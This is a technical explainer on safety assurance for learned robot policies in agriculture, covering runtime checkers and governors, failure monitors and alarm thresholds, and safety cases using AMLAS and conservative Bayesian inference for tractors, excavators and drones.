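The checker first confirms that the image is recent, that both numbers are valid and that the position estimate is accurate enough to use. Then it limits the steering. If the wheels may turn by at most 20 degrees a second, they can move 2 degrees in a tenth of a second, so the checker reduces the 12 degrees to 5. Next it makes sure that the tractor could still stop before the geofence:

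$$v\,t_r+\frac{v^2}{2a}\;\le\;d$$

Here $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the half-second before the brakes act, $a$ the braking deceleration and $d$ the distance to the geofence. On this slope $a$ is 0.98 metres per second squared, so the speed limit is 4.0 kilometres an hour. The checker therefore sends 4.0 instead of 5. A cycle later the geofence is 11 centimetres closer and the limit is 3.8, so the tractor begins to slow.

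If the image is too old, the checker ignores the policy's output and starts the fallback. The brakes come on, the blades stop, and the tractor stays where it is until the supervisor restarts it.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) names these actions separately. A safety filter changes a command as little as possible, as when the checker reduced the speed, and a shield rejects or replaces an unsafe command. The paper uses "runtime assurance" only for switching to a trusted backup. According to the paper, this requires a backup and a rule for switching, not just an alarm.

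The calculation is reliable only if its value for braking deceleration is accurate. With the figure for dry grass, 4.9 metres per second squared, the checker would permit speeds up to 6.4 kilometres an hour and so allow the policy's 5 kilometres an hour. The tractor would actually need 1.7 metres to stop and would end up half a metre past the geofence.

An obstacle stop can work without the policy. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* describes an autonomous tractor whose front-mounted horizontal lidar triggered a relay in the safety circuit. The tractor's obstacle detection still had blind spots below the forward sensors, at the sides and at the rear.

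### The governor on a 30-ton excavator

In their study of September 2026, Heydari Shahna and colleagues put a limit of this kind, called a governor, behind an excavator policy. The policy outputs rates of rotation for the swing, boom, arm and bucket joints, and a feedback controller corrects them to bring the bucket tip closer to its target. The governor limits the corrected rates. Every tenth of a second, the software uses the result to update the angle it commands for each joint:

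$$c_{k+1}=c_k+T\,u_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the commanded angle at step $k$, $u_k$ the permitted rate and $T$ the 0.1-second step.

The governor has to leave each joint enough room to stop. If a joint moves at rate $v$ and then slows at its maximum deceleration $a$, its commanded angle changes by

$$D(v)=T\left[v+(v-aT)+(v-2aT)+\dots\right]$$

where the sum ends when the terms reach zero. For movement towards an upper limit $q_{\max}$, the key inequality is

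$$D(u_k)\;\le\;q_{\max}-c_k$$

A matching inequality applies at the lower limit, and the rate may not change by more than $aT$ in one step.

The boom, for example, has an upper limit of 75 degrees, a maximum rate of 0.4 degrees a second and a maximum deceleration of 0.5 degrees per second squared. At full rate it needs 0.18 degrees to stop. When the commanded angle is 0.1 degrees below the limit, the governor limits the rate to 0.29 degrees a second, whatever the policy outputs.

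The stopping distance includes the next movement, $Tu_k$, so that movement can't carry the commanded angle past the limit. Heydari Shahna and colleagues use this to prove that commanded angles that start within their limits stay there while the governor remains feasible, meaning that at least one rate satisfies all the constraints. The formula also suggests that infeasibility should be rare. Since $D(u)=Tu+D(u-aT)$ for rates above $aT$, each step leaves enough room to slow down by $aT$ in the next, so a governor that starts from rest within fixed limits should always find a permitted rate, apart from rounding errors. If it doesn't, the fallback reduces the previous rate to zero at the maximum deceleration, which takes 0.8 seconds when the boom is moving at full rate.

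The proof does not guarantee that the real joints stay within their limits. The governor calculates how far a joint can still move from the commanded angle, not the measured one, so a sticking valve or a sagging boom could put the real joint outside its limit even when the command is within it. In simulated runs with a hydraulic disturbance, the typical gap between command and joint was up to 0.2 degrees, or about 3.5 centimetres at a reach of 10 metres. The proof doesn't cover collisions or soil forces either. The swing joint has no angle limit, so the governor would not stop the bucket from swinging into a truck.

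All the results come from simulation. Every run with the learned controller in the main comparison finished without a controller fault or a joint-limit violation, as did all 88 runs in a further study. The governor enforces the limits on commands by design, so these counts are mostly a check that the software works as derived, and are weaker evidence about the policy. In a separate set of 64 simpler simulations, one run timed out 40 centimetres from its target while the governor was working normally.

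The simulated machine was also very slow. At its maximum swing rate of 0.6 degrees a second, it takes two and a half minutes to make a quarter turn and can stop within a third of a degree. At ten times that rate and the same deceleration, it would turn about 30 degrees before stopping. A governor for a working excavator would need stronger braking or much more room.

The study gives little evidence that learning from operators helps. Policies that started from weights trained on operators' recordings beat those that started from random weights in only 16 of 30 comparisons, about what chance would produce. From those starting points, both kinds of policy trained on commands from the same programmed teacher, which may have left little for the operators' data to add.

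### Thousands of checks an hour

The excavator's governor works out the permitted range of rates without using the policy's output. Some checkers instead test each proposed command and let the policy try again after a rejection. Wan and colleagues show that this can be much less safe than it seems. If every proposal is unsafe and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing, the chance that one gets through in ten tries is

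$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}=0.40$$

FlowRow generates 32 paths at once, and with that many proposals the risk would be 81 per cent. If the checker makes the same mistake on every proposal, trying again adds no risk, but engineers rarely know how closely the mistakes are related. Calculating the whole permitted range first avoids the problem, because the range stays the same however many commands the policy tries.

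Risk also adds up over time. Wan and colleagues put an upper limit on the total risk by adding the risks of all the checks, and a tractor checked ten times a second has 36,000 of them an hour. Meeting the target of one dangerous failure per million hours this way would require each check to have at most a one in 36 billion chance of permitting something unsafe. No field trial could confirm a chance that small, though the true total may be far lower than the sum because mistakes tend to cluster. The geofence calculation itself makes no random errors, and nearly all the uncertainty is in its inputs, such as the tractor's position and the grip of the grass.

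### Unfamiliar inputs and failing runs

Engineers can specify the location of a ditch or the limit of a joint in numbers, but they can't do this for a collapsed trellis or a policy that has begun to steer from side to side. To detect these problems they use run-time monitors, many of which are themselves learned.

One type of monitor measures how far the current input is from the training data. For instance, engineers can train a network to reconstruct images from the demonstrations and treat a badly reconstructed image as unfamiliar. Another method, random network distillation, uses two networks. The first has fixed random weights, and the second learns to predict the first one's output on the demonstrations. Its predictions tend to be poor on inputs unlike the demonstrations, so a larger error indicates a less familiar input.

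An unfamiliar input doesn't always mean that the run is failing. A blue crate beside the row may be new to the policy but make no difference to the steering. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) therefore adds a second stage, in which a model that interprets images and text discards harmless oddities. Conversely, a tractor that never sets off because of the inertia problem receives only familiar images, so a monitor that flags unfamiliar inputs would not detect the failure.

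Other monitors check the run itself. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), combines two checks. The first compares the action sequences the policy plans from one moment to the next, since a policy that keeps changing its plan may steer into something. The second uses video to judge whether the task is progressing. For a mowing tractor, a wheel sensor and a timer would be enough to detect that it hasn't moved.

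### Setting the alarm threshold

These monitors produce a score, and engineers have to decide how high it must be to raise an alarm. Conformal calibration sets the threshold using only successful runs. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, use the formula

$$\lambda=s_{(\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil)}$$

$N$ is the number of successful runs, $s_{(1)}\le\dots\le s_{(N)}$ are the highest scores from each of those runs in ascending order, and $\alpha$ is the share of successful runs in which the engineers will accept a false alarm. The brackets $\lceil\;\rceil$ mean rounding up.

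Suppose the tractor completes 19 rows successfully, and the highest score among them is 7.2. With $\alpha=0.05$, the formula gives $20\times0.95=19$, so the threshold is the nineteenth-lowest score, 7.2. If the next successful row comes from the same source as the others, each of the 20 rows is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new row has at most a one in 20 chance of exceeding 7.2.

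Lower false-alarm rates require many more successful runs:

| False alarms accepted | Successful rows needed | False alarms at 40 rows a day |
|---|---|---|
| 5% of rows | 19 | Up to 2 a day |
| 1% of rows | 99 | Up to 2 in five days |
| 0.1% of rows | 999 | Up to 1 in 25 days |

The guarantee holds on average over all the sets of rows the engineers might have recorded. With only 19 rows, there is about a 14 per cent chance that the threshold they get has a false-alarm rate above 10 per cent.

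The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the monitor will detect any failures, as *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out. A monitor that produced random numbers would meet the guarantee and detect about 5 per cent of failing runs.

The one-in-20 figure depends on exchangeability, which means the runs would have been equally likely in any order. Nineteen rows from May and one from August don't satisfy this. The rows look different by August, so even good runs may score above 7.2 and the tractor may stop in row after row. A seasonal change could also lower the scores and hide failures. In *Autonomous Vineyard Exploration using LiDAR Sensing* (2026), sparse late-season foliage made a robot's row detection unstable, which was its main cause of failure.

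Cutting recorded drives into segments does not make the data exchangeable. Segments from one drive share its light and surroundings, so they don't represent a drive in another season. Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025), in *InFeR*, divide drives into segments that don't overlap and argue that exchangeability then holds.

In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how changed conditions affect FAIL-Detect, a monitor they developed for robot arms. Its threshold varies over the course of a run. They calibrated it in familiar conditions, then changed the colour of a towel or crumpled it and put a spatula beside it. With most scoring methods the monitor became less accurate, and in some tests it marked nearly all the successful runs as failures. Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better. For the mower, that means a supervisor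 has to follow the tractor through at least 19 good rows at the start of each season, and those rows should be spread over several orchards and days.

A team under pressure to finish the mowing might raise the threshold until the stops end. *Who Improves the Robot?* warns that this can hide declining safety. *SAFECAST* (2026) instead explores training and calibrating the monitor on deliberately altered scenes so that it copes better with change.

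### Detection rates indoors and outdoors

Xu and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of about 76 per cent in simulation and 74 per cent on real robot arms. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failing runs that the monitor detects and the share of successful runs that it does not flag, so guessing would give 50 per cent. These figures come from the best of several scoring methods in each test, so a team that chose one method in advance would probably do worse.

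Huang and colleagues built a monitor for a surgical robot that learns how the camera image should change after a given series of commands. Its score rises when the real image doesn't match. With a camera at the robot's wrist, it detected 95.6 per cent of 320 failing runs and raised false alarms in two of 80 successful ones. The scoring method that had worked best in FAIL-Detect caught 61.9 per cent with the same number of false alarms. With a fixed camera, the new monitor detected only 46.2 per cent of failures, so the camera's position mattered even more than the method.

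Most of those failures were staged. The wrist-camera monitor detected 98.7 per cent of the staged failures but 87.8 per cent of those that arose naturally. If the same is true outdoors, tests with staged faults will overstate how well a mower's monitor detects failures in ordinary work. The wrist-camera monitor's alarms also came, on average, about a second after the failure began. In that time the mowing tractor would travel 1.4 metres, and it would then need another 0.9 to 1.7 metres to stop.

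Fewer results come from outdoors. Wang and colleagues tested InFeR on a four-legged robot with imitation-learned navigation, running 20 trials for each type of failure. Depending on the type, it detected 90 to 100 per cent of cases and handled 70 to 100 per cent correctly. Even 20 detections in 20 trials give a lower confidence bound of only 86 per cent on the detection rate. The researchers show false alarms as curves over a range of thresholds, so there is no single false-alarm rate to compare with these detection figures.

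Biardeau, Capelle-Laizé and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Memory-Enhanced Video Transformers*, trained a camera monitor for a two-tonne weeding rover. The rover's safety lidar is 80 centimetres above the ground to avoid false alarms from the crop, so it misses anything lower. They trained the monitor on 5,400 images of rapeseed without obstacles. In rapeseed, the monitor gave an image with an obstacle a higher score than a clear one in 97.3 per cent of random pairs. In maize, which was not in its training data, the figure fell to 88.0 per cent, and small shadows caused high scores. Two rival methods reached about 92 per cent in maize, so some monitors may work better than this one when the crop changes.

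A grower cannot tell from these percentages how often the rover would stop. If a monitor checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one in a thousand, it raises a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

*An Attentional Recurrent Neural Network for Occlusion-Aware Proactive Anomaly Detection* (Schreiber, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor meant to predict failures about three seconds ahead for a small robot driving under crop leaves. The best version had an F1 score of 0.69, which a monitor would get if it caught 69 per cent of failures and 31 per cent of its alarms were false. Earlier monitors often raised false alarms when leaves covered the camera and lidar at the same time. Schreiber and colleagues reduced these false alarms by giving their monitor a memory of the row from just before the sensors were covered.

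### Validating the monitor

A monitor is another component that engineers have to validate, and showing a 95 per cent detection rate again takes 59 tests without a miss. Simple limits are much easier to check than learned monitors. A tester can command 8 kilometres an hour and see whether the tractor stays below 5, or freeze the camera image and time how long the tractor takes to stop. Huang and colleagues suggest dedicated checks for simple faults like a frozen camera, which most of the learned monitors in their comparison usually missed.

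After the policy is retrained, the geofence check stays valid as long as Wan and colleagues' conditions hold, because it doesn't depend on how the policy works. A conformal threshold may need to be replaced, since it usually comes from the policy's own successful runs and the retrained policy may behave too differently for it to still apply. *Who Improves the Robot?* recommends testing the policy, monitor and backup together after a change to any of them.

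A more serious problem is that the monitor may fail at the same time as the policy, as can happen with redundant software. Suppose the policy fails in one row in 1,000, and half of these failures happen in thick dust. The monitor catches 99 per cent of failures in clear air but only 20 per cent in dust. A team that tested the monitor only in clear air would expect one undetected failure in 100,000 rows, but the true rate is about one in 2,500.

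A better algorithm may not help if the dust hides the difference between a safe scene and a dangerous one. Wan and colleagues proved that

$$\bar\alpha+\beta+\delta\;\ge\;1$$

For the tractor, $\bar\alpha$ is the chance of driving on when someone is lying in the grass, and $\beta$ is the chance of stopping when nobody is there. $\delta$ measures, from 0 to 1, how well the sensors can tell the two scenes apart. If thick dust makes the two scenes look identical, $\delta$ is 0, and a monitor that misses the person at most 1 per cent of the time must stop in at least 99 per cent of empty, dusty rows. If $\delta$ is 0.3, it must stop in at least 69 per cent of those rows.

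The only ways to avoid this are to stop in thick dust or to get better information. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends that layers of protection use partly independent evidence. A second camera beside the first adds little in dust, whereas a pressure-sensitive bumper still works. But a second sensor may have its own blind spot. A lidar mounted as high as the weeding rover's would miss a person lying in the grass even on a clear day.

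Frequent stops can also be dangerous, because false alarms can train operators to disregard the real ones, as *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. The risk of injury also depends on how bystanders behave, so it cannot be calculated from a detection rate alone. *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment* (2025) calculates this risk for a robot that treats crops with ultraviolet light, comparing different detection systems and levels of awareness among the people nearby.

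### Stopping a tractor and landing a drone

For a tractor, stopping is usually the right fallback, but the machine may cover most of its stopping distance before it starts to brake. Biardeau and colleagues calculated that their rover, with the slower version of the monitor, would need 0.63 metres to stop from 1.2 metres per second and would travel 0.41 metres of that before the braking command reached the wheels.

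More elaborate fallbacks can introduce new hazards. When InFeR raises an alarm, the robot retraces its recent movements or turns away from the part of the image that caused the alarm. If this doesn't work, it halts and calls for help. When something moved suddenly into its path, the robot recovered in 17 of the 18 cases it detected, compared with 11 of 18 when it chose its response at random. But with the camera blacked out, it spent 5 to 10 seconds on recovery attempts before calling for help. A tractor with a blind spot at the rear should not reverse for that long without a working camera.

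A drone in flight has no equivalent of brakes. It can hover only if it can still measure its own drift, and under a dense canopy it may rely on a camera for that. If dust affects the camera, the drone may begin to drift. At 0.2 metres a second, with a metre of clear air on each side, it would reach the branches in five seconds. Landing in the row may be safer, provided nobody is underneath.

The orchard drone that Wei and colleagues tested had conventional controllers for height and forward speed, which would keep working if only the policy had a fault. Any fallback uses battery power, so the checker should reject a command that would leave too little charge to land. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* similarly checks commands against a vehicle's remaining budget.

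*RESCUE* (2026) proposes judging an alarm by whether the action that follows it can still save the run. By that measure, an alarm early enough for a tractor may be too late for a drone. Testers can check this for a drone by triggering alarms in flight, in wind and on a low battery, and counting how often it lands safely.

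## Combining evidence in a safety case, before and after release

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It combines the results of the tests described so far, because none of them can show on its own that a tractor is safe to use around people. For the mowing tractor, the manufacturer might start with the narrow claim that the machine will not strike a person in a mown orchard by day at up to 5 km/h.

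### One claim taken apart

The claim is too strong as worded, because no test can show that something will never happen. The engineers have to replace "will not" with a rate, such as less than one strike per million working hours. The word "mown" excludes the first cut of the year, when somebody could be lying hidden in tall grass, so the claim covers only the later, regular cuts.

The engineers then divide the claim into smaller claims that they can support separately. In some places they have no evidence and have to make an assumption.

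| Sub-claim | Evidence | Assumption standing in for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tractor works only in short grass and daylight | Tests of the light sensor that stops work at dusk | The grower correctly reports when the grass was last cut |
| It stays below 5 km/h | Tests of the speed limiter on steep slopes | The tractor doesn't slide |
| It responds to a person at least 2 metres away | Runs towards dummies in several poses, with a confidence bound | The sensors register a dummy much as they would a person |
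| It then stops within 2 metres | Braking tests on wet slopes | No slope in use is more slippery than those tested |
| The bumper stops it harmlessly if the policy fails | Bumper tests on the same slopes | The bumper is no more likely to fail when the policy does |
| Nothing else could make it strike a person | Hazard analysis and a log of unusual encounters | The analysts have not missed anything important |

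Engineers often draw safety arguments in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of symbols for claims, evidence and assumptions. One symbol marks a claim that still needs support (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*).

Some assumptions in a safety case become rules for the user. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) gives the example of an infrared camera that detects workers by body heat. The camera may miss someone whose thick clothing hides the heat, so the manufacturer may have to restrict what workers wear. Similarly, the tractor's manufacturer would have to tell growers not to use the tractor in tall grass.

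Some growers will do so anyway. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, allow for this by assuming that the system always fails outside its operating domain. If a share $s$ of encounters happens outside the domain and the failure rate inside it is at most $f$, the overall failure rate is at most

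$$f(1-s)+s$$

Suppose the tractor may fail to respond to at most 5 per cent of the people it meets, and 2 per cent of those encounters happen in tall grass, where it is assumed to fail every time. The failure rate in short grass then has to be below 3.1 per cent. Showing this at 95 per cent confidence takes 97 dummy runs without a failure, instead of the 59 needed for a 5 per cent limit. If 5 per cent of encounters happened in tall grass, no number of runs in short grass would be enough.

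The whole machine's target also has to be divided among its parts. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, do this with fault trees, which are diagrams of the failures that can combine to cause an accident. They tried their methods on a simulated underwater vehicle and a real ground vehicle. But Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, points out that a measured failure rate is only a proxy for the rate in use, because nobody knows exactly how often each situation will occur. Burton therefore recommends adding evidence about the model's particular weaknesses and how well run-time measures catch its errors.

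### AMLAS with few demonstrations

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component. The method has six stages, each of which produces a piece of the argument. Companion guidance called SACE covers the whole machine and its surroundings, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*.

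AMLAS is mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset, especially classification. Behaviour cloning trains a policy this way, but the policy's errors can build up in use, so a tractor team has to give more weight to rollouts than a team with a classifier would.

In scoping, the first step, engineers decide which safety requirements the policy has to meet and which they can leave to other components. AMLAS lets them set less demanding requirements for the policy if a conventional component provides protection, which can help a team with few demonstrations a lot. For example, if a laser scanner can stop the tractor for a standing person without the policy, the team can concentrate its data on people the scanner would miss.

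In the second stage, the engineers make the policy's requirements measurable. For example, the policy might have to command a stop within half a second when somebody crouches 4 metres ahead, in any light from heavy cloud to low sun. Hawkins and colleagues warn that machine-learning teams often leave requirements implicit in the data, which is a particular problem for rare events such as a person stepping in front of the tractor.

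The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For demonstrations, this could mean that the camera was at the same height as on the finished tractor, the recordings include every kind of slope and light in the operating domain, the operator's commands were good, and there are enough stops and recoveries among the straight driving. A small team will struggle most with completeness. Even a road-sign example in the AMLAS guidance, with 43 signs and only three varying conditions, has 16,856 combinations. The team may leave gaps or fill some with simulated data, but it has to record and justify each decision, and often the most honest way to do so is to narrow the operating domain.

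AMLAS also requires separate data for development, internal testing and final verification, and the developers must not see the verification data. With recordings from six orchards, a team might use four for development, one for internal testing and one for verification, but one orchard can't show how much performance varies between orchards. Some verification data don't require an operator's demonstrations, because a person can look at a scene and judge whether the policy's choice is acceptable, as with the log crane.

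In the fourth stage, training, the team logs its decisions and compares candidate policies on the internal test data. If it compares 30 candidates in one orchard, the winner may just be the one that happens to suit that orchard. In the next stage, verification, people independent of the developers check each requirement with at least one test or mathematical proof. Hawkins and colleagues note that a proof that tiny changes to an image's pixels don't affect the output provides little evidence about performance in rain.

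In the deployment stage, the team tests the policy on the machine's own hardware. Paterson and colleagues give the example of a network compressed to run on a small computer. Compression can make the network's output less accurate, so engineers have to repeat the verification tests on that computer. The team can also use shadow deployment, in which the new system runs while an established one stays in control. On a tractor, the policy could compute steering commands while an operator drives. This is a cheap way to collect evidence from many orchards, but as in other offline tests, the policy's commands don't affect where the tractor goes.

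Paterson and colleagues list applications of AMLAS in healthcare, cars and aerospace, including a wildfire alert system, but none in field machinery. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts AMLAS to controllers that learn by trial and error, with the example of a vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) develops reusable safety arguments for a road-driving model that combines vision, language and action. The closest agricultural work is *Probabilistic modelling and safety assurance of an agriculture robot providing light-treatment*, which analyses the risk to people early in a robot's design. There seems to be no published AMLAS safety case for a field machine with an imitation-learned policy, so a tractor team would have to adapt the method themselves.

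### Adding operating hours to prior confidence

Operating hours without a dangerous failure strengthen a safety case, but only slowly. Bayesian inference combines them with what the assessors believed beforehand. Normally the assessors must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which nobody can justify in detail. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use a method called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor only has to state a confidence $\theta$ that the failure rate is no higher than some low value $\varepsilon$. Many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one least favourable to the safety claim.

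Suppose the claim is that the failure rate is at most $p$, which is higher than $\varepsilon$. In the least favourable case, a good tractor has a failure rate of exactly $\varepsilon$, and a bad one has a rate just above $p$, so that the claim is false but failures are still as rare as possible. Treating each hour as a separate trial, the confidence in the claim after $n$ hours without a dangerous failure is at least

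$$C=\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

For a claim of at most one dangerous failure per 1,000 hours, with $\varepsilon$ set at one per 10,000, the formula gives these results:

| Prior confidence $\theta$ | Failure-free hours needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 3,000 failure-free hours |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 830 | 99% |
| 50% | 3,270 | 94% |
| 10% | 5,710 | 62% |

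An assessor with no prior belief needs about 3,000 failure-free hours under the rule of three, while one who starts with 95 per cent confidence needs hardly any. The same season's work can therefore look like ample evidence or far too little, depending on what the assessor believed beforehand.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar spread for driverless cars. Kalra and Paddock had calculated a requirement of 275 million fatality-free miles. This fell to 69 million if assessors began with 90 per cent confidence that the cars were a hundred times safer than human drivers, and rose to 476 million if they began with 10 per cent confidence.

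A single failure can cancel the benefit of a strong prior. If the best rate anyone thinks possible is one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, one failure raises the tractor's required hours from 830 to about 9,950, even with 90 per cent prior confidence. The least favourable assumption is then that a good tractor would almost never fail, which makes the failure strong evidence that this tractor is a bad one.

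The method doesn't make very low rates easy to demonstrate either. No number of failure-free hours can support a rate below $\varepsilon$, because the assessor has expressed no belief about lower rates. An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours would still need 830,000 failure-free hours to support a rate of one per million.

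Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior confidence on how similar systems performed after passing similar checks, or on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Imitation-learned tractors have hardly any track record, so most of the confidence would have to come from components such as the speed limiter and bumper. Even thorough assessments can be badly wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples.

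### Releasing machines in stages

Staged release limits the harm if the prior confidence is misplaced. In the first season, the manufacturer might run ten tractors in flat, dry orchards with a supervisor walking beside each one. In the second, one supervisor could watch several tractors from the headland. The manufacturer might add slopes and wet grass later. The tractors have no record in newly added conditions, so the team has to count operating hours separately for each set of conditions.

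In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how large each step can be. They work out how much longer the machines can operate before the chance of a mishap becomes too high, rather than bounding the failure rate. They call this period the confidence horizon. In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the machine's design has no dangerous fault, and the method again assumes the least favourable case for everything else.

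Suppose ten tractors have worked 300 hours each without a mishap, and the manufacturer wants a 95 per cent chance of none in the next step. The results in the paper translate as follows:

| Prior probability of no dangerous fault | Further hours permitted | Tractors working one 300-hour season |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 600 | 2 |
| 82% | 3,000 | 10 |
| 90% | 9,000 | 30 |
| 93% | 30,000 | 100 |

Raising the prior from 90 to 93 per cent more than triples the permitted fleet, yet few assessors could justify choosing one figure over the other. A 95 per cent chance of no mishap also leaves up to a one in 20 chance of at least one, and people in the orchard would bear much of that risk.

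It is hard to justify assigning a substantial probability to a learned policy having no dangerous fault. Bishop and colleagues don't expect to justify such a probability for cars on public roads, so for a short early period they instead use confidence in a very low failure rate, which gives nearly the same result. They consider the method better suited to small fleets in restricted places, such as trucks in a mine. An orchard is more restricted than a public road but more varied than most mines.

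A growing fleet shortens the horizon in calendar time. With a constant fleet and a horizon of five times the past hours, two years of safe operation would support another ten. If the manufacturer adds tractors at a steady rate throughout, two safe years support only about 2.9 more. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years before production begins. Adding ten vehicles a month straight away cuts the horizon to ten months, while adding three a month for the first year keeps it above 15 months.

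### Records of failures and incidents

All these calculations depend on the operating records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a car's safety monitor, which can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to be cautious. A tractor's log should likewise distinguish a needless stop from a missed person, and should store the software version, the sensor data and the conditions.

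Incident reports from other machines can also correct an overconfident prior. Bishop and colleagues point out that early Space Shuttle software had a one in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that a fault in the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket. Both projects had invested heavily in verification. Dong and colleagues attribute several deaths to failures in Uber and Tesla cars, which use learned systems.

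Aviation operators must report serious incidents as well as accidents, and accident rates have fallen for decades. A comparable record for autonomous field machines would need to include near misses, recalls and hours worked. Without the hours, readers can't tell whether ten reported collisions happened over 10,000 hours or over a million, a hundredfold difference in the reported collision rate. A lack of reports may only mean that nobody was required to make them.

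### After retraining, a new implement or a new region

Testing supports a reliability claim only for the version of the software that was tested, as *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) stresses. Taken strictly, this means that the count of failure-free hours goes back to zero whenever engineers retrain the policy. Other changes affect different parts of the safety case:

| Change | Evidence that mostly still applies | Evidence to renew |
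|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | Braking, speed-limiter and bumper tests | Rollouts, dummy runs and monitor thresholds |
| New implement | Detection tests, if the implement doesn't block the sensors | Stopping distance, turning and clearance |
| New region | Tests of the limiter and bumper | Detection among local crops, grip on local soil and the frequency of each hazard |

Zhao and colleagues extend their method to cases where assessors believe that a new version, or the same version in a new place, is no worse than the old one. If $\varphi$ is their confidence in that belief, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the failure-free hours before and after the change, and $p_l$ is the best failure rate thought possible, the confidence in the claim after the change is at least

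$$C=\frac{m(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}}{m(1-\varepsilon)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\theta)(1-p)^{n_A+n_B}+(1-\varphi)(1-p_l)^{n_A}(1-p)^{n_B}}$$

with $m=\theta+\varphi-1$, which must be above zero. The last term in the denominator covers the possibility that the old version was nearly perfect and the new one is not.

With the tractor's earlier figures ($\theta$ and $\varphi$ both at 90 per cent, $p_l$ at one per 10 million hours) and no hours from the old policy, the retrained policy needs 1,730 failure-free hours to reach 95 per cent confidence. With 3,000 hours from the old policy it needs 1,350, about a fifth fewer. But with 10,000 it needs 2,070, because such a long safe record makes it more plausible that the old policy was exceptionally good, which doesn't help if the new one is worse.

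Oddly, starting afresh with 90 per cent prior confidence in the new policy would take only 830 hours. Zhao and colleagues found the same effect for cars. This happens because starting afresh assumes confidence in the new policy itself, whereas the comparison assumes only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) include both kinds of belief in an example of a driverless car going from winter to summer. They assume 90 per cent confidence that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse conditions make up 9 per cent of summer driving and 14 per cent of winter driving. In their calculation, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. An orchard team might struggle to justify even that, because summer brings better light but also denser foliage that hides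 more trunks.

Regression tests can strengthen the belief that a retrained policy is no worse than the old one. The engineers rerun the old dummy tests, simulated rows and every recorded failure. They can also run both policies on a season's recordings and examine each moment where the commands differ noticeably. In the tractor example, raising $\varphi$ from 90 to 99 per cent would remove the need for any new hours. But passing old tests can hardly justify 99 per cent confidence, because retraining may have introduced a fault that appears only in conditions the tests don't include.

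A staged rollout can detect some of those faults. The manufacturer might install the new policy on one supervised tractor, then on a tenth of the fleet, and keep the old version ready in case problems appear. AMLAS also requires teams to repeat its deployment stage for every update.

### Confirmation bias and hidden gaps

Critics say that safety cases invite confirmation bias. A team arguing that its tractor is safe will tend to look for supporting evidence, and may run fifty tests with standing dummies before trying one lying down. They also object to false precision, since a calculation can turn several guesses into a convincing figure such as 99.3 per cent.

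Research on conservative Bayesian inference gives the second objection some support. The least favourable assumptions depend on what the assessor wants to estimate. Zhao and colleagues show that assumptions chosen to be cautious about a confidence bound can give over-optimistic estimates of the average failure rate.

Defenders of safety cases reply that a pass mark hides more than a safety case does. Adler and Klaes argue that an auditor can check every document a standard requires without learning why those documents should show that the machine is safe. That reasoning is implicit in the standard and may rest on an outdated assumption, such as that safety functions are simple. Similarly, a tractor that responds to 95 per cent of dummies passes a 95 per cent threshold even if none of them was lying down. A safety case has to state that the dummies represent the people the tractor will encounter,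 so a reviewer can challenge that assumption.

This works only if the reviewer has a reason to look for gaps. AMLAS helps by keeping verification independent and its data hidden from the developers. Assurance 2.0, another approach that Salako and Muhammad describe, requires developers to explicitly address "defeaters", or reasons why a claim might be false. For the tractor, one defeater might be that the camera can't see a child crouching behind a trunk until the child is a metre away. That defeater should stay in the safety case until a test rules it out or the engineers change the machine.

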